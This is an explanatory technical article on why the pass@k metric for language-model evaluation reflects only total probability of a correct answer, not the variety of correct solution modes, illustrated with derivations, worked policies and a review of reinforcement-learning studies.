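# Why Pass@k does not measure mode coverage

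## Pass@k, solution modes and the three meanings of coverage

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers sampled from a language model for the same problem is correct, usually averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Researchers use it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers easily. They also use it to judge whether training has narrowed the range of solutions a model can produce, though this use is more doubtful.

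### Sampling and checking answers

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for each problem the model defines a probability distribution over complete answers. Two runs on the same problem are two draws from that distribution and may well differ. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the most likely tokens, with lower temperatures favoring them more. Every probability below is therefore for a model at particular sampling settings.

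A verifier then marks each answer correct or incorrect. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For formal proofs, it is a proof checker such as Lean. For ordinary mathematics problems, it often just compares the final number with a reference answer. This check is the weakest of the three because a faulty argument can still end in the right number.

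### Where pass@k came from

The forerunner of pass@k comes from *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system for turning pseudocode into C++ programs. The system proposed many translations for each line of pseudocode and searched for a combination that passed the tests. The paper's main metric was "success rate at B", the fraction of problems for which the system generated an accepted program within B trials. With 100 trials, the best method succeeded on 44.7% of problems, against about a quarter when the system used only its top translation of each line. The trials were not independent samples, because the basic search tried candidate programs in order of decreasing probability and never repeated one.

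Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited pass@k to Kulal's group and gave it the form that most researchers now use. They also introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had further trained on public code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem.

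Chen and colleagues scored programs with tests because earlier metrics compared a program's text with a reference solution, and so gave lower scores to programs that did the same job in a different way. They wanted every working program to count equally, so they designed pass@k not to distinguish between correct solutions.

### The estimator

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers per problem and record whether any of them passes. This gives a bare 0 or 1 for each problem, which makes the result noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of samples (200 in their paper), counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

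pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples, picked from the n without replacement, are all wrong.

Suppose a model produces 10 answers, 3 of them correct, and k is 2. There are C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs of answers. The 7 wrong answers form C(7, 2) = 21 pairs, and the remaining 24 pairs contain at least one correct answer. The pass@2 estimate is 1 − 21/45 = 0.533.

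The goal is to estimate 1 − (1 − P)^k, where P is the true chance that one sample is correct. The formula with binomial coefficients does this without bias. Any two of the ten answers are two independent draws from the model, so each pair fails with the same probability as a fresh pair, and averaging over all pairs leaves that probability unchanged. Substituting the observed success rate of 3/10 for P gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, but Chen and colleagues show that this method's estimates are too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing with replacement, so the same failed answer can appear twice in a pair.

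### Solution modes, correct mass and mode shares

Many problems have more than one good solution. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which a model can solve by factoring the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) or by using the quadratic formula. Both methods give the roots 2 and 3, so a verifier that checks the roots accepts both. The paper also describes two hypothetical answers that use the formula, one with the intermediate arithmetic written out and one without it. These answers follow the same strategy even though their text differs.

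A solution mode is a set of correct answers that a stated rule treats as the same solution. If the rule groups answers by strategy, the equation has at least two modes, factoring and the quadratic formula. Grouping them by wording would give far more, so a count of modes means little unless the rule is given.

Two quantities describe a model's behaviour on one problem. The correct mass, P, is the probability that a sample is correct. The mode shares, q, are the fractions of the correct mass that fall on each mode, and they sum to 1. For example, if a model factors correctly in 45% of its samples, applies the formula correctly in 15% and gets the rest wrong, its correct mass is 0.60, and its mode shares are 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 for factoring and 0.25 for the formula. Multiplying P by a mode's share gives the probability that a sample is correct and uses that mode.

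P and the mode shares can vary separately. A second model might solve the problem by factoring in 60% of its attempts and never use the formula. It has the same P as the first model, but its mode shares are 1 for factoring and 0 for the formula. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) that pass@k depends only on P, so the two models have the same pass@k at every k.

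### Three things people call coverage

Much of the confusion about pass@k comes from the word "coverage". Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use it for the fraction of problems that a model solves with any of its samples, which they note is the same as pass@k in coding tasks. Coverage in this sense, or problem coverage, grows with the number of samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

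Problem coverage is also a very lenient standard. Brown and colleagues observe that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence nonzero probability will reach perfect coverage. Even with a finite number of samples, coverage can be far higher than the accuracy a user would get. Sampling the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct 10,000 times per problem gave 98.44% coverage on a subset of MATH, a collection of competition-style problems. When Brown and colleagues chose one final answer per problem from these samples, by majority vote or with a learned scoring model, accuracy was at most 41.41%.

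A stricter usage counts a problem only if the model solves it reliably, with P above some threshold such as one half. The metric Cover@τ, where τ is the threshold, is based on this idea. It still counts problems, but it leaves out those that the model solves only once in 10,000 attempts.

Mode coverage, by contrast, is the number of a single problem's solution modes that a model produces within a given number of samples. A hypothetical model shows how far the three meanings of coverage can diverge. It gets 100 samples on each of four problems, and each problem has exactly two modes.

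| Problem | Correct mass P | Mode shares q | Chance of at least one correct answer | P at least 0.5? | Expected modes found, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | yes | 1.00 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | yes | 2.00 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.99 | no | 1.84 |
| D | 0.001 | 1 and 0 | 0.10 | no | 0.10 |
| All four | | | 77% | 50% | 62% |

The model is most reliable on problem A, yet it only ever finds one of the two solutions. On problem C it fails 19 times out of 20 but will probably still find both solutions. Someone who reads the 77% as a measure of variety would misjudge both problems.

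Such readings are common in the literature. The plainest example is in *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024), which correctly defines the metric as the proportion of problems with at least one passing program, but three sentences later says that "Pass@5 and Pass@10 reflect performance in diversity". Hu and colleagues, whose quadratic example clearly separates the modes, write that under pass@k "performance depends on maintaining multiple conceptually distinct strategies" across the k samples. This is false for their own quadratic, because a model that factored it correctly every time would score a perfect pass@k for every k with one strategy.

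The slide has an understandable origin. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100, and they attributed the difference to the greater diversity of samples at higher temperatures. This is sensible, because if a model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, more varied samples have a better chance of including a correct one. But this diversity is among all answers, most of them possibly wrong, and it helps by raising P on hard problems, which it can do without adding a second correct solution to any problem.

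Some researchers distinguish between the meanings of coverage. In *LUMOS*, a study of what models retain from their training data, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe pass@k as measuring "coverage of correctness" and add that it does not account for the diversity of correct solutions.

### Why reinforcement learning made the question urgent

The distinction might have remained a matter of vocabulary if developers had not begun training models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts a problem, a verifier marks the attempts, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a fully open recipe for training language models, introduced the name and used RLVR as its final stage. The method is easy to scale up because it needs no human grading.

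A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, it samples a group of answers (64 in the original work) and gives each a reward. It then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The original rewards came from a trained scoring model, but in RLVR the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If 2 answers out of 8 are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. A group with only correct or only wrong answers gives no training signal because every reward equals the average, so the GRPO variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only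 groups with at least one of each. The score doesn't depend on how an answer reached its result, so a correct factoring and a correct use of the formula in the same group would both score +1.73.

Models trained this way do much better on the first try. It is harder to tell whether they have learned anything new, and pass@k at large k became the usual test for this. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early example, in which reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over K answers but not Pass@K. The paper interpreted this to mean that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, rather than strengthening its underlying abilities.

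Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this at scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argued that an average score understates the ability of a model that fails at first but would succeed with more attempts, and they used pass@k at large k to measure a model's "reasoning boundary". They then compared base models with the same models after RLVR. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens and hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained counterpart at k = 128.

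Lucky guesses could explain such a result in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues checked for them by hand. Among the hardest grade-school word problems in GSM8K that the base model could solve, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. The crossover is therefore decent evidence about which problems a model can solve, but some of the paper's wording suggests more than that. Yue and colleagues define their measure as the proportion of problems solved and call it "coverage of solvable problems", but they also describe the result as narrower "reasoning coverage", which a reader could easily take to mean fewer ways of reasoning.

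According to Rath and colleagues, the field now treats pass@1 as the measure of capability and implicitly uses pass@k at larger k to check whether the model lost diversity of solutions in gaining that capability. The reasoning is that if a model has discarded alternative correct paths, the loss should show up in pass@k once the model gets enough attempts. Convenience is probably another reason, since pass@k needs only the verifier that training already uses, while counting modes requires someone to decide which solutions are the same. But discarding a path lowers pass@k only if the model's total probability of producing a correct solution also falls. If a model stops using the quadratic formula but its rate of correct factoring rises by the same amount, it has lost a mode and its pass@k is unchanged.

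## The argument: pass@k depends only on total correct probability

For a single problem, pass@k follows from the correct mass P in a few lines of algebra, and the result does not depend on how P is divided among the modes.

### The derivation

Suppose a problem has M solution modes, and let p₁, p₂, …, p_M be the probabilities that one sample is correct and uses each mode. No answer belongs to two modes, so these probabilities add up to the correct mass:

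P = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M.

One sample fails with probability 1 − P. If the k samples are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − P) multiplied by itself k times, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of what RLVR adds to a model, derives the formula in the same way. The formula depends only on the sum of the mode probabilities, so a model that uses one mode can have the same pass@k as a model that uses a hundred.

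Pass@k rises with P. Its slope is k(1 − P)^(k−1), which is positive whenever P is below 1 and is the same whichever mode gains the probability. With P = 0.40 and k = 4, raising P by 0.01 adds about 0.008 to pass@4, whether the gain goes to the model's usual solution or to one it has never produced. Training that eliminates several modes therefore raises pass@k at every k if the remaining modes gain more probability than the eliminated ones lose.

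Pass@1 is P, so *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) writes the formula in terms of pass@1. On one problem, the true pass@100 therefore contains no information that the true pass@1 lacks, and a larger k cannot reveal hidden variety. Two models' curves also cannot cross on one problem, because the model with the higher P is ahead at every k. The crossovers that Yue and colleagues reported can arise only because a benchmark averages over many problems.

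### Three policies for one problem

Suppose a problem has four valid solutions, or modes, such as the four acceptable colorings of a small graph. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over its outputs. Policy A gives each mode a probability of 0.10. Policy B gives one mode 0.70 and the others zero. Policy C gives the four modes a total of 0.95, split 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%.

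| Policy | Probability of each correct mode | P | Pass@2 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.640 | 0.870 |
| B | 0.70, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.910 | 0.992 |
| C | 0.8075, 0.0475, 0.0475, 0.0475 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.99999 |

The most even policy has the lowest score. Training A into B would lose three of the four solutions, and even a million samples from B would not produce them. Yet pass@4 would rise from 0.870 to 0.992, so a developer might well conclude that the model had kept its range of solutions. Any probability above 0.40 on the surviving solution would give B a higher pass@k than A at every k.

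Policy C is less drastic because it keeps all four modes, but each minor mode appears in only 4.75% of samples, less than half as often as under A. Whether C counts as more or less varied than A depends on how a metric weighs accuracy against evenness, but pass@4 does not depend on evenness.

Pass@k does fall when a model loses a mode and that mode's probability goes to wrong answers. If A lost one mode this way, P would drop to 0.30 and pass@4 to 0.760. The score would be the same if all four modes survived and each shrank to 0.075. So a fall on one problem is good evidence that the model has become less likely to be correct, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost a mode.

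### The argument in print

Several groups published this argument in 2026, usually in papers that introduced something else. Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, needed to measure the variety of solutions from their new training algorithm. They objected that pass@k does not distinguish a model that finds several correct solutions from one that repeats a single solution.

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) makes the same point and adds that pass@k also doesn't depend on how the incorrect probability is divided. If two models are wrong equally often on a problem, they get the same score, even if one repeats a single mistake and the other makes a hundred different ones.

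Rath and colleagues treat this as a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the property people use it to certify. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out that because pass@k increases with P, a policy that is right more often can score higher even if its solutions are less diverse.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, found that the basic RLVR training objective is also unaffected by how a policy divides its probability among correct solutions. The objective is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over problems. A policy that always gives the same correct solution and a policy that divides its probability equally among all correct solutions both reach the maximum value of 1. Yet Lochab and colleagues also describe lower pass@k after training as a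 sign of diversity collapse. By their own equations, concentrating a fixed total correct probability on fewer solutions would not change a problem's pass@k.

Other papers give the correct formula but misinterpret it. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) and *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) both say, in nearly the same words, that pass@k emphasizes a model's ability to generate diverse solutions. Both then define it as the probability that at least one of k rewards equals 1, where each reward records only whether an answer was correct.

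### When attempts depend on one another

The formula and the standard estimator both require independent samples. Ordinary repeated sampling provides them because every attempt starts from the same prompt and uses fresh random numbers. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analyzed released sampling logs and found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations of coding agents that set n to the number of test cases run on a single program, because test cases are not separate attempts.

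Similar attempts can still be independent, and when they are, similarity affects pass@k only if it changes P. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that similarity among outputs reduces the effective number of attempts and therefore the probability of success, but it assumes independent sampling when it states the formula. Policy B has a higher pass@k than policy A even though all of B's correct answers belong to one mode.

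Dependence between attempts does change pass@k, even when the modes and their probabilities stay the same. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probabilities, considers two programs that pass a task's tests with probabilities 0.30 and 0.80. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.86. If the weaker program succeeds only where the stronger one does, it is 0.80. If they never fail together, it is 1. Similarly, policy A's pass@2 is 0.64 with independent samples, but it would be 0.40 if the two attempts always succeeded or failed together, and 0.80 if they never succeeded together.

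*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately makes samples dependent on each other to get more from a fixed number of them. All possible answers can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. Ordinary sampling picks k random points on this line. The paper's most effective sampler picks k evenly spaced points and shifts them all by the same random amount, and any point that passes the end wraps around to the start. Each point on its own is still uniformly random, so each answer is still drawn from the model's distribution, but the points can't bunch together.

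Li and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can raise pass@k above the smaller of kP and 1. On four kinds of puzzle, their sampler came close to that limit and matched ordinary sampling with 25% to 47% fewer samples. They also devised a new estimator, because the usual one is invalid for dependent samples.

Pass@k need not reward variety even when the samples spread out like this. With four evenly spaced points, a single mode of length 0.40 always contains at least one of them, so pass@4 is 1. If we instead divide the 0.40 into policy A's four modes, each starting 0.25 after the last, the points land in either all four modes or none, and pass@4 is only 0.40. This layout is contrived, but it shows that pass@k now depends on how often successes coincide, which the number of modes does not determine.

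Another way to depart from the formula is to give each attempt a different instruction. Shah and colleagues train a model to respond to a strategy number in its prompt, then make one attempt with each number. If the strategies succeed with probabilities a₁, …, a_k and the attempts are otherwise independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_k).

Suppose one strategy succeeds with probability 0.80 and another never does. Trying each once gives a 0.80 chance of at least one success, while picking a strategy at random for each of two attempts gives only 0.64. But if the strategies are two valid methods that each succeed with probability 0.40, both approaches give 0.64, and having a second correct method brings no gain. The benefit of trying each strategy once comes from unequal success rates. Shah and colleagues' proof that distinct strategies raise pass@k assumes that a strategy further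 from the base model also differs more from it in success rate. In their tests on grade-school mathematics, their method raised pass@k by an average of 3.4% for Qwen 2.5-7B but lowered performance on another model.

Finally, a model may see its earlier answers when it gives several in one response. Kang and Zhang (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to name locations in China by province, city and district. Five hundred requests for a single location produced only 11 different locations. When the model gave 500 answers in lists of 5, it named 22 different locations, and in lists of 10 it named 80. Training can strengthen the effect. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a model trained to list several diagnoses in one response gave nearly twice as many different answers as a model trained to give one. But *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the variety within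 such lists stopped growing early in training when the reward did not specifically encourage it.

For attempts made in sequence, let hᵢ be the probability that attempt i succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_k),

and the original formula is the special case in which every h equals P. Methods that let a model learn from failure raise the later terms. *ReAPO* (2026), for example, gives a small model a second attempt that takes account of the verified failure of the first. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, this matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses.

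Every h describes what happens after all earlier answers have failed, so once a list contains one correct answer, the rest of it has no effect on the score. A list that follows its first valid coloring with three different valid ones scores the same as a list that repeats the first coloring three times. Dependence between answers can change pass@k a great deal, but pass@k still doesn't count modes.

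### When the verifier makes mistakes

The derivation also treats every accepted answer as correct, but a verifier that checks only the final number can accept answers reached by faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this weakness to challenge the conclusion that Yue and colleagues drew from base models overtaking trained ones at large k. They argued that base models often reach the right answer through inaccurate or incomplete reasoning, and that a large k gives them many chances to do so by luck.

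Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are correct. Wen and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning and checked that judge's reliability by hand. On this measure, RLVR improved a 32-billion-parameter model at every K they tested, up to 1,024.

The correction can be large. If 1% of a model's samples reach the right answer by sound reasoning and another 4% reach it by luck, pass@64 is 0.96 but CoT-Pass@64 is 0.47. So the objection matters for anyone using pass@k to decide which problems a model can really solve. But CoT-Pass@K doesn't measure variety either, because it uses the same formula, with the probability of a soundly reasoned correct answer in place of P. If policies A, B and C always reason soundly when they are correct, their CoT-Pass@4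 scores equal their pass@4 scores of 0.870, 0.992 and 0.99999.

More generally, pass@k measures the probability that the verifier accepts something. *MatryoshkaThinking* (2025) gives the chance of acceptance for one sample as

P × (true positive rate) + (1 − P) × (false positive rate),

where the two rates are the fractions of correct and incorrect answers that the verifier accepts. With a false positive rate of 1%, a model that cannot solve a problem at all would still have a pass@100 of 0.63. Multiple-choice questions are worse still, since random guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of 0.99. *ProxyThinker* (2025), which tests models on visual mathematics problems, excluded multiple-choice questions from its pass@k evaluation for this reason.

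Verifier errors can also make the division between modes matter. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects half of the correct answers in one of the four modes and makes no other mistakes. Policy B would have an accepted mass of 0.35 if it used that mode and 0.70 if it used any other. Pass@k would then depend on which mode the policy preferred, but it still would not measure how many modes the policy had. Policy A's accepted mass would also be 0.35, so it would have the same score as policy B using only the badly checked mode.

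### When one success is enough

The best defense of pass@k, which is consistent with the whole derivation, is that a user needs only one correct answer if a checker can pick it out. Shah and colleagues give the examples of code with tests and formal proofs in Lean, and *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) likewise describes pass@k as especially effective where a program can verify the answers. A programmer who needs a working sorting function gains little from three more of them. For that programmer, B is better than A and C is better still, so a metric that ranked A first would be misleading.

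*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) makes the more ambitious claim that pass@k with k above 1 directly tests whether a correct reasoning path exists anywhere in a model's output distribution. This is true with unlimited samples and a perfect verifier, but the paper stops at k = 8, where a solution with probability 0.01 has a 92% chance of not appearing. Even at very large k, the test would show only that at least one correct path exists.

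Bay and Yearick point out that most domains lack a sound checker, so a deployed system has to choose among its answers in some other way, such as a majority vote. Yang and colleagues show that the accuracy of a vote can diverge from pass@k. They sampled from three models in a way that made each model's likely answers even likelier, and the accuracy of a vote among the samples fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 percentage points. In a representative case that they examined closely, the total probability of correct answers had risen, which would raise pass@k, but the probability of the leading wrong answer had risen more.

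Where a sound checker exists, the defense justifies pass@k only as a measure of success. Variety can have a value of its own. d'Aliberti and colleagues note that several modes may give users a choice. Lochab and colleagues prove that, if a change could disable any set of correct solutions up to a given size, the policy that always answers correctly and divides its probability equally among the correct solutions keeps the most probability on working solutions in the worst case.

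Suppose each policy's most common solution stops working, perhaps because a software library has dropped a function, and the policy keeps sampling as before. In this worst case, A, the most even policy, does best, with a total correct probability of 0.30 and a pass@4 of 0.760. C keeps a correct probability of 0.1425, for a pass@4 of 0.459, and B falls to zero. If the disabled solution is instead equally likely to be any of the four, C has the best average pass@4 at 0.865, followed by A at 0.760 and B at 0.744. An even spread protects against losing the most common solution, but some users will reasonably decide that it sacrifices too much accuracy. They need the mode shares to decide, and the original pass@4 scores don't include them.

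## Why pass@k can still fall when a model narrows

Pass@k at large k often falls after RLVR, and models trained this way also tend to give more uniform answers. The two can happen together even though pass@k does not measure variety, because benchmarks average pass@k over many problems. The average depends on how the correct mass P differs from one problem to the next, and a model that narrows may end up almost always right on some problems and never right on others. Pass@k then falls at large k, whatever has happened to the solution modes within each problem.

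### Hedging between rival answers

Suppose a model answers statistics questions and cannot tell whether to divide by n or by n − 1. Half of the questions require n and half require n − 1. If the model always divides by n, P is 1 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest, so pass@k is 0.5 however many samples it gets. If it uses each divisor in half of its attempts, P is 0.5 on every question and pass@k is 1 − 0.5^k.

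Now suppose both answers are right on every question. Alternating between them doesn't raise pass@k, because a model that always gives the same one is already right every time.

| Right answers per question | Model's behavior | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two | Always gives the same answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One of the two | Gives each answer half the time | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
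| Both | Always gives the same answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | Gives each answer half the time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pass@k rewards a model for hedging between rival answers when only one is right, but not for alternating between two right answers, even though only the alternating would count as covering two solution modes.

For two samples, the effect has an exact size. If P has mean m and variance v over the problems in a benchmark, then

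pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − v.

Where one answer is right, both models have m = 0.5, but v is 0.25 for the model that always divides by n and 0 for the one that alternates. This difference in v accounts for the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.75. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes the general case as a trade-off between bias, which is the average error rate, and variance, which is how much the error rate differs between problems.

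Dang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. As they trained small models for longer on mathematics problems, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. On GSM8K, the average error rate fell while its variance between problems rose. They attribute this to "diversity collapse". They sampled 100 attempts per problem and measured the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and how similar the attempts were in meaning. The attempts became more alike on all three measures.

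Variety and pass@k therefore fell together, but pass@k reflects only part of what the models lost. A GSM8K problem has one right final answer, so pass@k falls when a model settles on a wrong answer but does not change when the model drops one correct sequence of operations in favor of another. In the same paper, Dang and colleagues prove that when a model chooses among several equally good strategies and one bad one, standard reinforcement learning, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, leaves it with a single good strategy. Variety disappears in that setting, while pass@k rises to 1 at every k.

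Their remedy was to average the weights of an early and a late checkpoint, which reduced both the average error rate and its variance. Raising the temperature also reduced the variance but increased the average error rate. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a shorter account of the work, also estimates the best pass@k available to someone who knew the model's probability for every final answer and so never tried the same answer twice. Ordinary sampling methods fell well short of this.

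### The distribution of correct mass over problems

With more than two samples, pass@k depends on the whole distribution of P, not only its mean and variance. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes that distribution with Cover@τ, the fraction of problems with P at least τ, and estimates P from the share of correct answers in a large sample. For example, a Cover@0.2 of 60% means that on 60% of the problems the model is right at least one time in five.

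Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. On a single problem, the slope of pass@k is k(1 − P)^(k−1), and adding up the slope from 0 to P gives back pass@k itself:

1 − (1 − P)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ, with τ running from 0 to P.

Each problem thus collects the weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at every threshold up to its own P. Over a whole benchmark, the weight at a threshold counts in proportion to the fraction of problems that reach it, and that fraction is Cover@τ. Hence

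pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

The weights form a Beta(1, k) distribution, which is the distribution of the smallest of k random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At k = 1 the weights are all equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves toward τ = 0. At k = 128, more than 99% of it lies below τ = 0.036, so pass@128 depends almost entirely on how many problems the model solves at least occasionally.

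In the statistics example, the model that always divides by n has a Cover@τ of 0.5 at every threshold. The model that alternates has a Cover@τ of 1 up to τ = 0.5 and 0 beyond it. The areas under the two curves are equal, but at k = 4, thresholds up to 0.5 receive 94% of the weight, so the alternating model's pass@4 is 94%.

Dragoi and colleagues point out that if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k must also be at least as high at every k. Two models' pass@k curves can therefore cross only if their Cover@τ curves also cross, meaning that one model solves more problems reliably and the other solves more problems occasionally. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) proves the stronger result that the pass@k curves cannot cross more often than the two distributions of P do.

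A pass@k curve known exactly for every k would determine only the distribution of P over the benchmark. It would not show which problems have which P, so two models could have the same curve but solve different problems. It would also contain no information about the mode shares, because the integral depends only on P. Real curves, which are estimated from a finite number of samples, also poorly distinguish values of P near zero. Yang notes that a problem with P = 0.001 and one with P = 0.00001 will usually both produce no correct answer in 256 samples. With 4,096 samples, the chance of at least one success would be 0.98 for P = 0.001 and 0.04 for P = 0.00001.

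Cover@τ measures reliability, so its stricter standard does not make it better than pass@k at detecting lost modes. Of the three policies for the four-solution problem, B (one solution, P = 0.70) and C (P = 0.95, mostly one solution) count as solving it at τ = 0.5. Policy A, which divides a P of 0.40 equally among all four solutions, does not. G-Pass@k, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, also measures reliability. It is the probability that at least a fraction τ of k samples are correct. With k = 4 and τ = 0.5, it is 0.525 for A, 0.916 for B and 0.9995 for C, so the policy with the most even modes again ranks last.

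### The crossover between base and trained models

The best-known fall in pass@k is the crossover that Yue and colleagues documented, in which a trained model beats its base model at small k but falls behind at large k. Their main comparison paired four base models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The crossover appeared on every benchmark, from grade-school word problems to the AIME competition. A model from another project started nearly 30% ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and still fell behind. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined.

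The accuracy histograms look like a milder version of the statistics example. For the 7-billion-parameter model on Minerva, training increased the number of problems with an accuracy near 1 and reduced the number with low accuracies such as 0.1 or 0.2, but it also increased the number with an accuracy of exactly 0. The trained model's Cover@τ was therefore higher at high thresholds and lower at the lowest ones, which is enough to produce a crossover.

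Yue and colleagues concluded that lower output entropy, a measure of randomness, explains only part of the fall in pass@k. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Raising the temperature helps only where it raises P.

### How well the crossover holds up

Most published reports of crossovers are based on comparing two pass@k curves by eye. Yang argues that separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross, because all the points on a curve come from the same samples. Yang's test uses a confidence band that holds for all values of k at once, and it requires the band to show the trained model ahead at some k and behind at a larger k.

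Yang applied the test to nine publicly released trained models on 1,000 problems, with the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. The nine included the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had studied. All four had curves that visibly crossed, between k = 25 and k = 74, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the only one of the nine whose crossover passed the test. It passed narrowly and failed after a correction for testing many models.

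The token limit affected whether the pass@k curves of a base model and its trained counterpart crossed. Base models often write longer answers, and an answer that runs out of tokens before reaching a result counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, this happened to 30.6% of one base model's answers and 12.2% of those from its trained counterpart, DeepScaleR-1.5B. On the same problems, the two models' curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with statistical support at 32,000.

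These results weaken the case for a general crossover, but they don't refute it. Many of the tests had little power. For ProRL-1.5B, the test had only about a one in five chance of detecting a loss of the size that Yang estimated. Yang then ran a cleaner comparison with 1,060 new competition problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models crossed their base model. DeepScaleR went from 7.6 percentage points ahead at k = 1 to 2.0 behind at k = 128, and ProRL went from 11.4 ahead to 2.1 behind. The evidence didn't support a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models, and one of them stayed ahead at every k up to 128. The crossover is therefore smaller and less general than it appeared in the early plots.

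*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also disputes diversity collapse, because pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence against a general fall in pass@k, but trained models usually still lead at k = 10, so it provides little evidence about crossovers at k = 100.

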